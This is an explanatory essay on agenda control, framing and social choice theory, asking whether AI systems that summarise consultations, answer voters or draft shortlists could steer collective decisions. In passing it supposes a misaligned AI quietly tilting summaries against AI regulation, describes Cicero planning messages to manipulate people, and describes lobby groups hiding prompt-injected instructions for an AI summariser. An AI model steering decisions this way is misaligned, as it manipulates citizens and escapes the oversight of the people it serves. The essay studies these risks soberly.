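# Could AI gain influence over collective decisions by controlling agendas and frames?

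## How the choice of options and frames can decide an outcome

Agenda control is power over which options a group considers, and in what order. Someone who has it can change what a committee or an electorate decides without changing what any member wants. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the theory in the second half of the twentieth century, with human agenda-setters in mind, such as committee chairs, party leaders and the officials who word referendum questions. Artificial intelligence now does some of this work. Voters ask chatbots what a ballot measure would do, and officials use language models, the programs behind those chatbots, to summarise what the public has told them. AI systems could therefore influence collective decisions without openly arguing for anything, either because their developers direct them to or because the systems pursue aims of their own.

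Framing is a related kind of influence that changes how people see the options but not the options themselves. A frame is a presentation that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others in the background. A plan to rebuild a road can be presented to voters as a question about taxes or as a question about accidents, and both presentations can be accurate. Agenda control and framing both differ from overt persuasion, which is arguing openly for a conclusion, as an editorial does when it urges readers to vote yes. A voters' guide that urges nothing, but puts the cost in its first line and the accident figures in its ninth, may also move votes, and it gives readers no conclusion to argue with. Here, "steering" means moving a decision toward an outcome by choosing options, order or frames without openly arguing for that outcome.

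### A vote that depends on its order

Suppose a council of three equal blocs must choose among options A, B and C. The first bloc ranks A over B over C, the second ranks B over C over A, and the third ranks C over A over B. The council votes on two options, drops the loser, and then votes between the winner and the remaining option.

If the council starts with A against B, the first and third blocs prefer A, so A wins. A then loses to C, which the second and third blocs prefer. If the council starts with B against C, B wins with the votes of the first and second blocs and then loses to A. If it starts with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote wins every time, so a chair who wants C only has to leave C out of the first vote.

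Social choice theorists, who study how individual rankings combine into group decisions, call this pattern a cycle. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Each result accurately reflects what a majority of the council wants. Because the council has no single favourite for the chair to override, a complaint about the order of the votes is hard to justify.

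So far everyone has voted sincerely, that is, for whichever of the two options they like better at each step. A shrewder first bloc would notice that A, if it survives the opening vote, goes on to lose to C, the option this bloc likes least. It would do better to vote for B, because B beats C. The outcomes change if all three blocs look ahead in this way:

| First vote | Result if blocs vote sincerely | Result if blocs look ahead |
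|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | B |
| B against C | A | C |
| C against A | B | A |

Even when voters look ahead, the chair can still get any of the three options, but must pick a different opening vote than with voters who don't. On the standard account, longer agendas give the chair less control. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which an agenda-setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. According to the article, however, that literature covers only one type of agenda, in which motions and amendments are voted on in pairs. When the other types that parliamentary practice allows are included, the agenda-setter's influence grows again, even over strategic voters. Looking ahead also requires each voter to know how the others rank the options and which votes will follow. Legislators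 often have this information, which members of the public answering a poll or consultation usually lack.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other when options differ along two or more dimensions, such as how much to spend and where to spend it, and no option beats every other. In principle, a chair who knew everyone's preferences and could propose anything could therefore reach any result, as long as voters chose the option they preferred in each vote.

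An agenda-setter probably has less power in practice than in principle. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, under majority voting of this kind, it is much easier to move a group toward the middle of its members' views than away from it. Plausible agendas will therefore probably end somewhere in that middle region. On this account, an agenda-setter can choose among moderate outcomes but would struggle to reach an extreme one.

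### Riker's heresthetic

The political scientist William Riker thought that this sort of manoeuvre made up a large part of politics. He called it "heresthetic", from a Greek word for choosing, and contrasted it with rhetoric. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle in *William Harrison Riker*, rhetoric involves persuasion, while heresthetic involves manipulating the setting in which people reach a political outcome. Riker regarded both as techniques of winning, but wrote that with heresthetic, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all" (quoted in Tulis, 1991, *Comment*).

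A rhetorician wins by changing what people believe or want, while a heresthetician leaves beliefs and wants as they are and changes the choice people face. This can mean adding an option, removing one, changing the order of votes, or raising a consideration that splits the other side. The last method overlaps with framing. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who applied Riker's idea to the case for merging local councils, describe the heresthetician as working with tastes the audience already has, often by shifting the debate to a different dimension.

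Riker's main example was the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and its long argument over how to choose a president. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) first sorts the alternatives into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible alternative, including hereditary succession, which for ideological reasons the framers never took up. A smaller set contains the feasible alternatives, and the smallest contains those the delegates actually discussed or voted on. Much of the contest was over which alternatives got into the smallest set.

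For most of the summer the leading plan was for the national legislature to elect the president. On 24 July it beat a plan for special electors by seven states to four. A month later John Rutledge of South Carolina moved that the two houses vote on the president as one body. The small states had only just won equal votes in the Senate, and those votes would count for less in a joint ballot because the House was larger. Rutledge's motion also passed by seven to four. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who detested legislative election in any form, then moved again for electors, and this time the vote was a tie.

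The old version of legislative election had beaten electors, the joint ballot had beaten the old version, and electors had tied with the joint ballot. The delegates saw a deadlock and handed the question to a committee. Nearly all its members opposed legislative election or were allied with those who did. The committee proposed the electoral college, which passed by nine states to two. Riker thinks that without Rutledge's motion there would have been no cycle, and legislative election would probably have survived.

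This account calls for some caution because one comparison in the cycle is a tie, Riker admits he guessed at what Morris did inside the committee, and the political theorist Gerry Mackie has disputed Riker's historical cases more generally. Still, the episode differs from the A, B, C example in that Rutledge, who introduced the new option, lost by it. He wanted to recover ground for the large states and instead gave his opponents a second chance. Adding an option can change an outcome in an unintended direction, so anyone who wants to steer decisions reliably needs a fairly good idea of how the others will respond.

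### The flying club

The best-known evidence on whether an agenda can sway real people, not just outcomes in mathematical models, started in a flying club. Charles Plott and Michael Levine were members of the club, which was large and had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. According to their paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), preliminary discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

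The club could not vote on a few hundred fleets two at a time in one evening, so the agenda used votes between sets of options. One question removed a group of fleets, and the next divided those that were left. Only one member knew the agenda's purpose, which *Dimensions of Parallelism* (Plott, 1986) later described as getting the club to choose the fleet that member liked best. Although the theory behind the agenda was untested and the designer knew little about what the other members wanted, the club used it and chose the intended fleet.

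An invented case shows why votes between sets of options give an agenda-setter extra power. Five members must choose between a fleet of trainers, a fleet of fast touring aircraft (tourers), and a mixture. Two members rank trainers first, the mixture second and tourers last. Two have the reverse order. The fifth ranks the mixture first, then trainers, then tourers. The majority preferences form no cycle, and the mixture beats each of the other fleets by three votes to two in a head-to-head vote.

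If the chair first asks whether the fleet should have one type of aircraft or a mixture, and members back whichever set contains their favourite, four of the five vote for one type. That eliminates the mixture, and an all-trainer fleet then beats an all-tourer fleet three to two. If the chair instead first asks whether the fleet should include any tourers, three members say yes, which eliminates the all-trainer fleet, and the mixture then beats the all-tourer fleet. Both questions seem like sensible places to start. Under the first agenda, the two members who most wanted tourers could have saved the mixture by voting for it in the first vote, but only if they had known how the fifth member would break the later tie.

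Members who must choose between sets of options need some rule of thumb. They may back the set that contains their favourite option, or avoid the set that contains the one they most dislike. Because it is uncertain which rule a member will use, Plott and Levine's theory treats each voter as drawing at random from several such rules.

Plott says nobody can ever know whether the agenda decided the club's fleet or the members would have bought the same aircraft anyway, because the meeting happened only once. But the two men could recreate the choice in a laboratory. They knew some of the members' preferences from a questionnaire sent out after the meeting. They recruited groups of participants and gave them similar preferences by telling each person privately how much he or she would earn under each possible group decision. The options were labelled only with letters, so that feelings about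 aeroplanes couldn't interfere, and there were fewer of them than the club had faced. Where the experimenters changed the club's preferences, they tried to make it harder for the agenda to influence the outcome. The agenda was mathematically identical to the club's.

Levine and Plott then held the preferences fixed and changed the agenda, and the groups' decisions changed with it. They reported the experiments in 1977 and set out the formal model the following year. Because of these results, they said, the club's choice could not be dismissed as an accident.

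Plott says that this inference from the laboratory to the club rests on two assumptions. The first is that the members' real preferences resembled the ones in the laboratory, which more experiments can address. The second is that the members turned their preferences into votes in the same way as the paid participants did. This is a theory about behaviour, and Plott concedes that how much to trust it is a matter of judgement.

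There is less evidence about where the method fails. The 1978 article claims control only "within a range of circumstances" and says that nobody yet knew the limits of that range. It also calls for better principles for predicting an agenda's effect. Eight years later, Plott reported that a variety of preferences had so far produced no exception to the theory, but results from small groups voting on letters for money don't show where the limits are either. One limit follows from logic alone. If more than half of the members put the same option first, and they always vote for the set that contains it, no sequence of questions can defeat it.

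Agenda control can also work through a single vote rather than a sequence. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied a setter who proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject in a referendum. The setter's power depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a voter in the middle of the electorate wants spending of 100 and dislikes overshooting and undershooting equally. If a rejection would leave spending at 60, this voter will accept anything up to 140. If it would leave spending at 90, the limit falls to 110. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more spending the setter can get approved, even though the voter's choice is free and fully informed.

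### Weights and scores

Framing needs a slightly different model, because the options stay put and the voter's judgement of them moves. Take the road project again. A voter scores it −2 on cost and +3 on safety, and scores doing nothing at 0. Let *w* be the weight this voter puts on cost, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that safety gets the remaining 1 − *w*. The project's total is then

−2*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 5*w*.

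At *w* = 0.5 the total is +0.5 and the voter says yes. At *w* = 0.7 it is −0.5 and the voter says no. The answer switches at *w* = 0.6, even though the voter's beliefs about the road's cost and safety have not changed.

This is a salience effect, in which a judgement changes because a consideration gets more weight, while beliefs stay the same. In an argument effect, new information or reasons change the judgement, and the model represents this as a change in a score. Suppose the same voter, with *w* still at 0.5, reads that the road will cost far more than anyone had said, and lowers the cost score from −2 to −4. The total is again −0.5 and the vote is again no. Since the ballots are identical in the two cases, a researcher has to ask voters what they believe, as well as how they would vote, to tell the effects apart.

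The same arithmetic shows which voters a frame cannot move. A voter who scores the project +3 on both considerations will support it whatever the weights. A voter who scores it −1 on cost and +9 on safety has a total of 9 − 10*w*, where *w* is the weight on cost, and will support it as long as cost gets less than nine-tenths of the weight. Shifts in emphasis matter for voters who see both advantages and drawbacks and are already close to undecided. Experiments are needed to measure how large these shifts are in practice.

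Actual messages tend to mix the two effects. A leaflet that opens with the price draws attention to cost, but it may also be where a reader first learns the price. The reader may also take the prominence of cost as a hint that well-informed people worry about it, which is some reason to give it more weight. The distinction between salience and argument also differs from the distinction between steering and overt persuasion. For example, "Safety should count for more than money" is an open argument about *w*, while a guide that reports only the true facts favouring one side changes scores without openly arguing for anything.

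The model contains no correct value of *w*. Someone who had never considered the cost, and whose *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after a reminder, may be judging better than before. It is therefore difficult to say that a frame has distorted a vote, rather than just changed it, without a neutral baseline, meaning an agreed unbiased framing to compare it with.

### Where AI systems come in

AI systems mostly play a part early in a collective decision, when many loosely defined possibilities become a short list for people to discuss. They rarely set the order of votes in a legislature.

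Answers to voters are the clearest case. When a person asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure, the reply has to put something first and leave something out, so it directly affects *w*. Summaries of public consultations work more like an agenda, because a ministry may receive thousands of submissions and the minister reads a few pages about them. If forty people proposed another route for a road and the summary omits it, that route drops out of the considered set even though nobody voted against it. Drafting resembles Romer and Rosenthal's referendum. When the deadline is tomorrow and the fallback is a blank page, a committee will accept a first draft some distance from what it would have written. Shortlists come closest to the flying club. A system that sorts three hundred proposals into groups and then discards whole groups is settling the equivalent of "one type, or a mixture?", usually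 out of sight of the people who will vote on the last five.

A tilt in any of this material can arise in three ways. It may be accidental, for example because the model's training text discussed roads mainly in terms of money, or because the people who rated its answers during training preferred ones that began with money. A tilt that favours the same side across many outputs is called a directional skew, whether or not anyone intended it. The company that builds or deploys the system, or someone who controls that company, may also introduce the tilt deliberately, in which case the system is developer-directed. Such a company could instruct its chatbot to lead with the burden on business whenever a user asks about regulating technology firms. Finally, the system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system might, without being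 asked, summarise proposals to restrict AI in a way that made them look costly.

The same paragraph could come from any of these sources, but the remedies differ. A developer who learns of an accidental skew has every reason to correct it, while one who ordered the tilt has every reason to keep quiet, so outsiders have to discover it. If the system is misaligned, the developer may know no more about the tilt than the public does. The three would also differ in aim. Accidental skew pushes the same way whatever a group's members want, and in a council split like the one above it could make A, B or C win. Someone who wants C to win has to find out how the blocs rank the options and then keep C out of the first vote.

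## The case that AI could gain influence this way

Plott and Levine steered one meeting of one flying club. The worry about AI is that something similar could happen in thousands of decisions at once. Philosophers, AI safety researchers and critics of the technology industry have each supplied parts of the argument for this, though none of the works discussed here makes all of it. Put together, it has five premises:

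1. AI systems increasingly produce the options and summaries from which people decide.
2. Steering uses preferences that people already hold, so it meets less resistance than argument does.
3. Each choice of emphasis is defensible on its own, so a tilt shows only across many outputs.
4. One model serves millions of people, so its tilt is the same everywhere.
5. Whoever controls the model therefore gains influence over collective decisions without holding office.

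Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Premise 3 is partly a matter of logic, because if there is no single correct weight to give cost, a writer can defend almost any choice of which fact to put first. Premise 5 mostly follows from the others, but it adds the empirical claim that somebody can choose the direction of the tilt and keep it there.

### AI systems as suppliers of options

Some of the best evidence for premise 1 comes from projects meant to improve democracy with AI. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews these projects and identifies four uses of language models: summarising what the public says, combining opinions into proposals, standing in for voters by predicting their preferences, and running discussions. In one project, Recursive Public, participants posted short statements about AI policy, and a language model grouped and summarised their arguments.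 The process ended with an agenda, in the form of a list of priorities for further discussion.

Another project, Generative Social Choice, gave the language model GPT-4 people's statements and preferences. The model wrote new statements that it predicted would win more support, and could predict how each participant would judge any alternative. A chair with both abilities would have a great advantage over John Rutledge, whose joint ballot in 1787 backfired because he misjudged how the other delegates would respond.

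AI can also affect a decision before anyone lists the options. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), AI systems help define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. A housing committee that receives its applicants ranked by predicted cost has partly accepted cost as the basis for its decision, even if no member proposed it.

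In *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, Chaudhary and Penn (2024) give a commercial reason to expect more of this. A technology company that places a language model between people and the web becomes the intermediary for whatever they look up. They quote Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who predicted in 2023 that language models would be "on the front end of just about everything".

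Premise 1 would fail if officials used AI only to polish text after settling the options, or if they routinely read the public's submissions alongside the AI summary. Lazar and Manuali's review can't establish whether officials do either, because few results were available when they surveyed the field in mid-2024. At that point, ministers had promoted AI summaries of consultations more than researchers had studied them.

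Lazar and Manuali also think that people in a sufficiently open debate will put forward a wide enough range of proposals even without AI's help. They raise this point against the hope that AI-written proposals will improve democracy, but it also counts against premise 1. If a ministry's summary omits a possible route for a road, an opposition party or a newspaper can raise it. This is less likely to happen with the many small decisions that no newspaper covers.

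### Resistance to steering

People who dislike the conclusion of an open argument can look for flaws in it. Steering a decision through its agenda or framing gives them less to dispute, because it can work without their giving up any belief.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, draws on decades of research into the mass media. In their reading, direct persuasion by the media has had modest effects that depend heavily on circumstances, while the media have had more influence over which issues get attention and how people describe them. The draft therefore predicts that people who rely on a few similar models will encounter a narrower range of framings and arguments, not that AI will convert whole populations to one ideology.

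Chaudhary and Penn describe how this might feel to users. A language model's replies "prompt back", affecting what a person writes or asks next, even though people think of themselves as the ones prompting. They compare suggested wording to the "snap to grid" function in drawing software, which pulls a roughly placed line onto the grid. Someone who accepts the suggestion may feel that it says what they meant all along. They warn, borrowing from the media theorist David Savat, of control so subtle that it "masquerades as choice".

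None of this evidence compares steering with open argument on the same question. The media research is about newspapers and broadcasters, and the snap-to-grid comparison describes a mechanism but does not measure its strength. Several of Chaudhary and Penn's other examples, such as personalised chatbots that campaign on behalf of a politician, are ordinary persuasion.

Less resistance also doesn't guarantee more effect. Voters who have largely made up their minds may not resist a change of emphasis, yet still vote the same way. Experiments could refute premise 2 as stated by showing that people resist a slanted summary as much as they resist an open argument. Even if the premise survived, it would be unimportant if experiments showed that open argument changes far more votes despite the resistance.

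### Defensible one at a time

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) state premise 3 most directly, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Phan and most of the co-authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. They argue that language models influence political opinion more by treating the two sides unevenly than by arguing openly. A model might add caveats only to one side's claims, or hold one side to a higher standard of proof. Word order can also favour one side. Reporting that a speech contained controversial claims but was well received leaves a different impression from reporting that it was well received but contained controversial claims.

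Phan and colleagues call each of these techniques "individually defensible" and say that the broader pattern is "only detectable in aggregate". Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an even-handed assistant would open with the costs of a proposal half the time, and a tilted one does so 60% of the time. A single answer that opens with costs is hardly evidence of anything, since both assistants often produce one. Over 1,000 answers, the tilted assistant would open with costs about 600 times, while the even-handed one would almost never do so more than 550 times. (This takes for granted that half is the right share, which the two sides may well dispute.)

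An ordinary user sees only a handful of a chatbot's answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this with a slanted newspaper, which its competitors can criticise because everybody can read the same page. Chatbot conversations are private, so users have no shared place to notice that the answers all lean the same way.

But premise 4 weakens premise 3. If a model has the same tilt everywhere, an outside tester can find it by asking enough questions, as Phan and colleagues did with a benchmark of paired political requests. The argument that a tilt would go unnoticed is therefore more convincing about individual users than about the world at large. Tilts are harder for testers to find in a system that runs inside a ministry, on confidential documents and with instructions that outsiders can't see. Premise 3 would be less plausible if readers could reliably spot a tilt from one answer,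 or if testers usually found and publicised tilts before they affected many decisions.

### One tilt in many places

Lazar and Manuali accept that the civil servants who summarise consultations today also have biases. But each can process only a limited number, so over enough consultations their biases will probably cancel out. A model can handle vastly more cases, so its biases affect many more of them.

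Suppose each of a hundred clerks leans one unit for or against road-building, at random. Their leanings will mostly cancel out, typically leaving an average of about a tenth of a unit. If all hundred instead use a model biased one unit in favour, the average is a full unit. The clerks' leanings only cancel out this way if they are independent, and people who work in the same ministry for the same minister may well share some of them.

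The market for AI is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. It warns that a failure in one company's service could cause failures at many other companies at once. The estimate covers businesses, though, so it is weak evidence of which systems voters or ministries use. The three companies also have several models each, and these could lean in different directions.

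Competition might increase variety. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some pressure toward variety in scientific research, where a model that always produces similar ideas is at a disadvantage. They see much less of this pressure in government communications and legal work, where buyers tend to prefer consistent, cautious language.

The same draft describes another trend that complicates premise 4. Assistants that remember their users and try to please them may harden each person's existing views. A model that emphasises cost when answering people worried about tax, and safety when answering people worried about accidents, does not tilt its answers the same way for everyone. Even so, tailored answers could all favour the same outcome. Someone who wanted the road built, for example, could have a model tell cyclists about accidents and shopkeepers about extra trade. Premise 4 depends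 on a common direction of this kind, and researchers could look for one by putting the same consultation through several models, with different instructions and for different kinds of user. If the summaries did not lean in a consistent direction, the premise would be wrong.

### Influence without office

An AI developer could gain control over an agenda without first winning the election or committee post that a politician usually needs. Developers write documents, sometimes called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how a model should behave, and these affect which framings it treats as legitimate when someone asks about policy. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a government that buys the model gets those defaults with it. They contrast this with exclusion from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country facing exclusion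 knows it is under pressure, but a government may never notice the priorities built into its drafting software.

Buyers can often change a model's defaults by giving it their own instructions or training it further. They can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. The developer therefore has the most influence over institutions that lack the staff or authority to make such changes. If most governments made them routinely, premise 5 would be much weaker.

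Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence more broadly, over the economy, culture and the state, through many small steps and without AI systems ever seizing power. On their account, people influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human work and thought to function. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw on this reasoning and add a comparison with oil states, whose governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

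The thesis overlaps with agenda control when politicians ask AI for advice on what to legislate. Humans remain sovereign in name because they still cast the votes. But a parliament without the time or expertise to write its own bills would be in much the same position as the residents in Romer and Rosenthal's referendum, who could reject a budget but not propose another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that none of this requires AI systems to scheme. The thesis is therefore a better argument that voters could lose influence than that any particular company or system would gain it.

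The thesis also assumes that people won't successfully push back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the thesis includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down, and so depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. A legislature that noticed its dependence on AI could, for example, hire more staff and draft its own bills again. Whether legislatures would do so in time probably depends on how visible the dependence is.

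### Who would be steering

Much of the support for the five premises concerns biases that nobody intended. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the risks they describe can come from systems that are helpful and follow their developers' policies. Lazar and Manuali worry about summaries that miss rare but important points, such as the objections of a minority whom a policy would seriously harm. The argument's conclusion, however, requires someone or something to aim for a particular result, and the uncertainties depend on who or what that is.

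A developer has the means, since one line of instructions might be enough and the model need not be especially capable. The open questions are whether the company would benefit and whether it would be caught. Chaudhary and Penn focus on the incentive, stressing that language model development is closely tied to advertising. They note that Microsoft promised "new value for advertisers" when it added a language model to its search engine in 2023. AI companies also have a stake in how governments tax and regulate them.

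Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that a committee can summon an official and question them under oath. But a model's explanation of its output may not reflect how it produced that output, and trade secrecy can keep investigators from seeing its training data. The case against developers would be weaker if independent auditors could inspect the instructions and training records of the main models, or if companies that biased their products usually lost more from customers leaving than they gained from policy changes.

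A misaligned system would already have access, because people ask it for summaries. It is much less clear that such a system would have an aim stable enough to favour the same side across millions of separate conversations, or that it could work out which emphasis would serve that aim. Chaudhary and Penn's main example, Cicero, bears on the second point. Meta announced Cicero in 2022 as a system that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. One part of the system makes a plan, and a language model writes messages to suit it. Cicero played at a human level, so an AI system can plan what to say to get people to act in a certain way. However, Diplomacy players expect the others to manipulate them, and Cicero's builders gave it the goal of winning, so it provides little evidence about whether a system would develop political aims of its own.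 Evidence that models' tilts never match any such aim would count against this version of the case.

A developer and a misaligned system would both benefit from knowing how a group is likely to respond. Chaudhary and Penn describe research in which language models answer surveys in place of people with a given background. One team ran its simulations for $29. Someone could use these stand-ins to test a message or an agenda before trying it on real people. Researchers disagree about how closely the stand-ins match the people they represent, but the flying club's agenda suggests that rough predictions may be good enough.

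Outsiders could also steer a decision through a language model. Lazar and Manuali point out that when an important decision depends on one, people have an incentive to manipulate the model through what it reads, a technique called prompt injection. A lobby group might hide instructions to the summariser in its response to a consultation. The group would then influence the decision without building or controlling the model or holding office, a possibility that premise 5 leaves out.

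## The case that the danger is overstated

There are two main ways to doubt that AI could gain influence by steering. One is to argue that steering rarely changes what a group decides, whoever does it. The other is to accept that steering works but deny that AI makes it worse, because somebody has always chosen the options and an AI system might choose them more fairly.

### Why steering might be weak

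In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. AI did not upend the 2024 elections, though many commentators expected it to, and Simon and Altay think that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered far more. Their first reason is that large numbers of people are hard to persuade by any means. They cite a review of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. In another study they cite, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

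Simon and Altay also stress that attention is scarce. A message has no effect unless somebody notices it, and during a campaign it competes with many other messages and with entertainment. Most people rely on a few trusted sources for political news, so they would seldom see misleading material from anywhere else. Simon and Altay accept that politicians affect which issues get attention and how people frame them, but describe this influence as limited and reciprocal. For example, voters use their party's position as a shortcut, but stop following it when it conflicts too strongly with their interests.

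Most of this evidence concerns messages that arrive uninvited and openly favour a side, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure is already paying attention to the answer. Few people used chatbots this way when Simon and Altay wrote. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by August 2026 millions were using chatbots to find information about elections. If chatbots become one of the few sources people trust, the fact that people rely on a few sources will no longer be reassuring. Simon and Altay also allow that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. That describes a consultation about a road better than it describes a presidential election.

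A tilt also gives the people it disadvantages a reason to undo it. Shepsle (2003), in *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)*, developed an idea implicit in Riker's work, that politicians who are out of power drive political change because they want to change their fortunes. If a voters' guide plays down accidents, the people who want the road rebuilt gain by talking about accidents. They don't have to suspect that anyone tilted the guide, only notice that their best argument is missing. Parties, unions and residents' associations routinely supply missing arguments, though only experiments can show whether a late counter-frame cancels an early frame.

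Rules also limit agenda-setters. Levmore, in *Public Choice Defended*, points out that the procedure most legislatures use, voting on motions and amendments, will select an option that beats every other option head to head, if there is one. In the invented flying-club example, the mixture would have won in any order if the rules had required votes between the fleets themselves, two at a time, and members had voted sincerely. But such a rule protects only the options that somebody proposes, so it won't protect an option that an AI summary has dropped unless a member revives it.

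### Lincoln at Freeport

Gerry Mackie makes the best-known historical argument for doubting the power of agendas. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) argues that agenda control, cycles and related problems are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to count against democracy. Dowding (2006), in a largely critical review titled *Can Populism Be Defended?*, says that, according to critics, Riker's school has produced only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation from nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie examined each one and concluded that the manipulation had not happened or that the evidence for it was very weak. Mackie doesn't deny that politicians try to manipulate agendas, but claims that nobody has shown an attempt succeeding, because other politicians are too shrewd to fall for it.

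Riker's most ambitious example was Abraham Lincoln's election as president in 1860. One episode in it took place in 1858, when Lincoln was challenging Stephen Douglas for a Senate seat in Illinois. The Supreme Court had recently ruled, in the Dred Scott case, that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. In a debate at Freeport on 27 August, Lincoln asked Douglas whether the people of a territory could lawfully exclude slavery before statehood.

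Riker presented the question as a trap. Saying no would offend Illinois voters who opposed the spread of slavery, while saying yes would offend the Southern Democrats whose support Douglas needed to become president. Douglas said yes, arguing that slavery could not survive without local police regulations, which a hostile legislature could refuse to pass. He kept his Senate seat. In 1860 the Democrats split between Douglas and a Southern candidate, John Breckinridge, and Lincoln won the presidency with 40% of the popular vote.

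Historians have doubted that Lincoln planned any of this. Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Freeport, August 27, 1858* collects their views. The story rests largely on Lincoln's supposed remark to friends before the debate that he was "after larger game" and that the battle of 1860 was worth a hundred of this one. Lincoln's law partner, William Herndon, passed the remark on but did not believe Lincoln had used those words. Douglas had already given the same answer several times, and Southerners knew his position. Lincoln had put the question to him in July. The biographer Benjamin Thomas thought Lincoln was probably trying to widen the breach between Douglas and President Buchanan's supporters, who wanted Douglas to lose the Senate race. The historian Don Fehrenbacher wrote that Lincoln exploited the political circumstances but had not produced them.

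Mackie's dispute with Riker is about the election of 1860 itself. As Mackie summarises it in the chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Riker believed that Democratic leaders had kept slavery off the agenda since 1820, and that their opponents spent years looking for an issue that would split the Democrats. Riker estimated how voters ranked the four candidates of 1860 and found a cycle among the top three. In the next chapter, *Antebellum politics concluded*, Mackie finds no such muddle. Douglas wins under five other voting rules, including head-to-head comparison and a run-off. On Mackie's account Lincoln won because the actual system ignored many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln, and the fault lay with that system. (Nobody polled voters in 1860, so both accounts depend on estimates of what they wanted.)

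If Mackie is right, majority opinion in 1860 was coherent, and Riker's best example of a contrived cycle fails. *Is Democracy Impossible?* argues more generally that real people's rankings tend to be at least mildly similar, so reasonable voting rules usually pick the same winner. But agenda control can work without a cycle, because when a ballot counts only first choices, an extra candidate can split the majority and change the winner, even if one of the other candidates would have beaten every rival head to head. So even on Mackie's account of 1860, whoever decides how many options appear on the ballot has some power.

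### What Riker's defenders reply

Dowding thinks the historical chapters are the best part of Mackie's book but objects that they leave out the flying club, which Mackie set aside as distasteful. Dowding sees the club as a clear case of successful manipulation that shows how much a manipulator gains by knowing more than everyone else.

Dowding illustrates the same point with a numerical example, slightly simplified here. Five people from a business school and four theologians are going to a reception that will serve only one drink. Each person ranks a list of drinks, and a drink scores 0 for last place, 1 for the place above it, and so on. The business school people put beer first and coffee second. The theologians, who don't drink alcohol, put coffee first and beer last. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25.

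The organiser, who wants alcohol, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business school ranks all four between beer and coffee, which widens beer's lead on each of their ballots from one point to five. The theologians rank all four below beer, so coffee's lead on their ballots stays at five. Beer now wins by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee. But if the theologians realise what the organiser is doing, they can move beer to the bottom of their ballots, and coffee wins by 56 to 45.

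Mackie's evidence comes mostly from professional politicians, the people most likely to recognize this kind of manipulation. It applies less to members of the public who receive a shortlist from an AI system and don't know what the system left out or why it included ten options instead of six.

Levmore replies to Mackie differently, arguing that someone who can keep adding options can eventually split almost any majority. Suppose a legislature would rather give $1 billion in aid to Egypt than to Greece or Turkey. An opponent could propose requiring Egypt to spend the money in the United States, or raising the sum to $1.2 billion, and keep making proposals until one divides Egypt's supporters. Mackie thinks cycles among such similar options do little harm, but Levmore answers that $200 million matters a great deal to voters whose top priority goes unfunded as a result. Levmore still doesn't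 think this discredits democracy, because the result is always one of the options that could win a majority.

A language model can write an almost unlimited number of variants of a proposal, which makes Levmore's manoeuvre easier. But the opponent still needs the right to put those variants to a vote, and other members can use the same software to write their own.

### Why steering might be ordinary

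Those who think AI steering is nothing new can point out that someone sets every agenda. Dowding notes that voters nearly always choose from the names on the ballot, which seldom include the person they would most like to see in office. He compares politics with buying a house. The seller asks £320,000 but would take £280,000, and the buyer offers £260,000 but would pay £300,000. They settle on £290,000. Each has manipulated the other, and most people would call it a normal sale. Dowding asks why manipulation should be acceptable in a market and not in a democracy, and suggests that in both we should look at the conditions under which people choose, including what information they have.

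On this view, the right comparison for an AI system is the person who would otherwise do the job. The committee that proposed the electoral college in 1787 was far from neutral, and a civil servant who summarises a consultation may know what the minister hopes to read. An AI system can read every submission and quickly write a second summary from the other side's point of view. Testers can also give it the same submissions a thousand times with small changes, which nobody could do with a committee chair.

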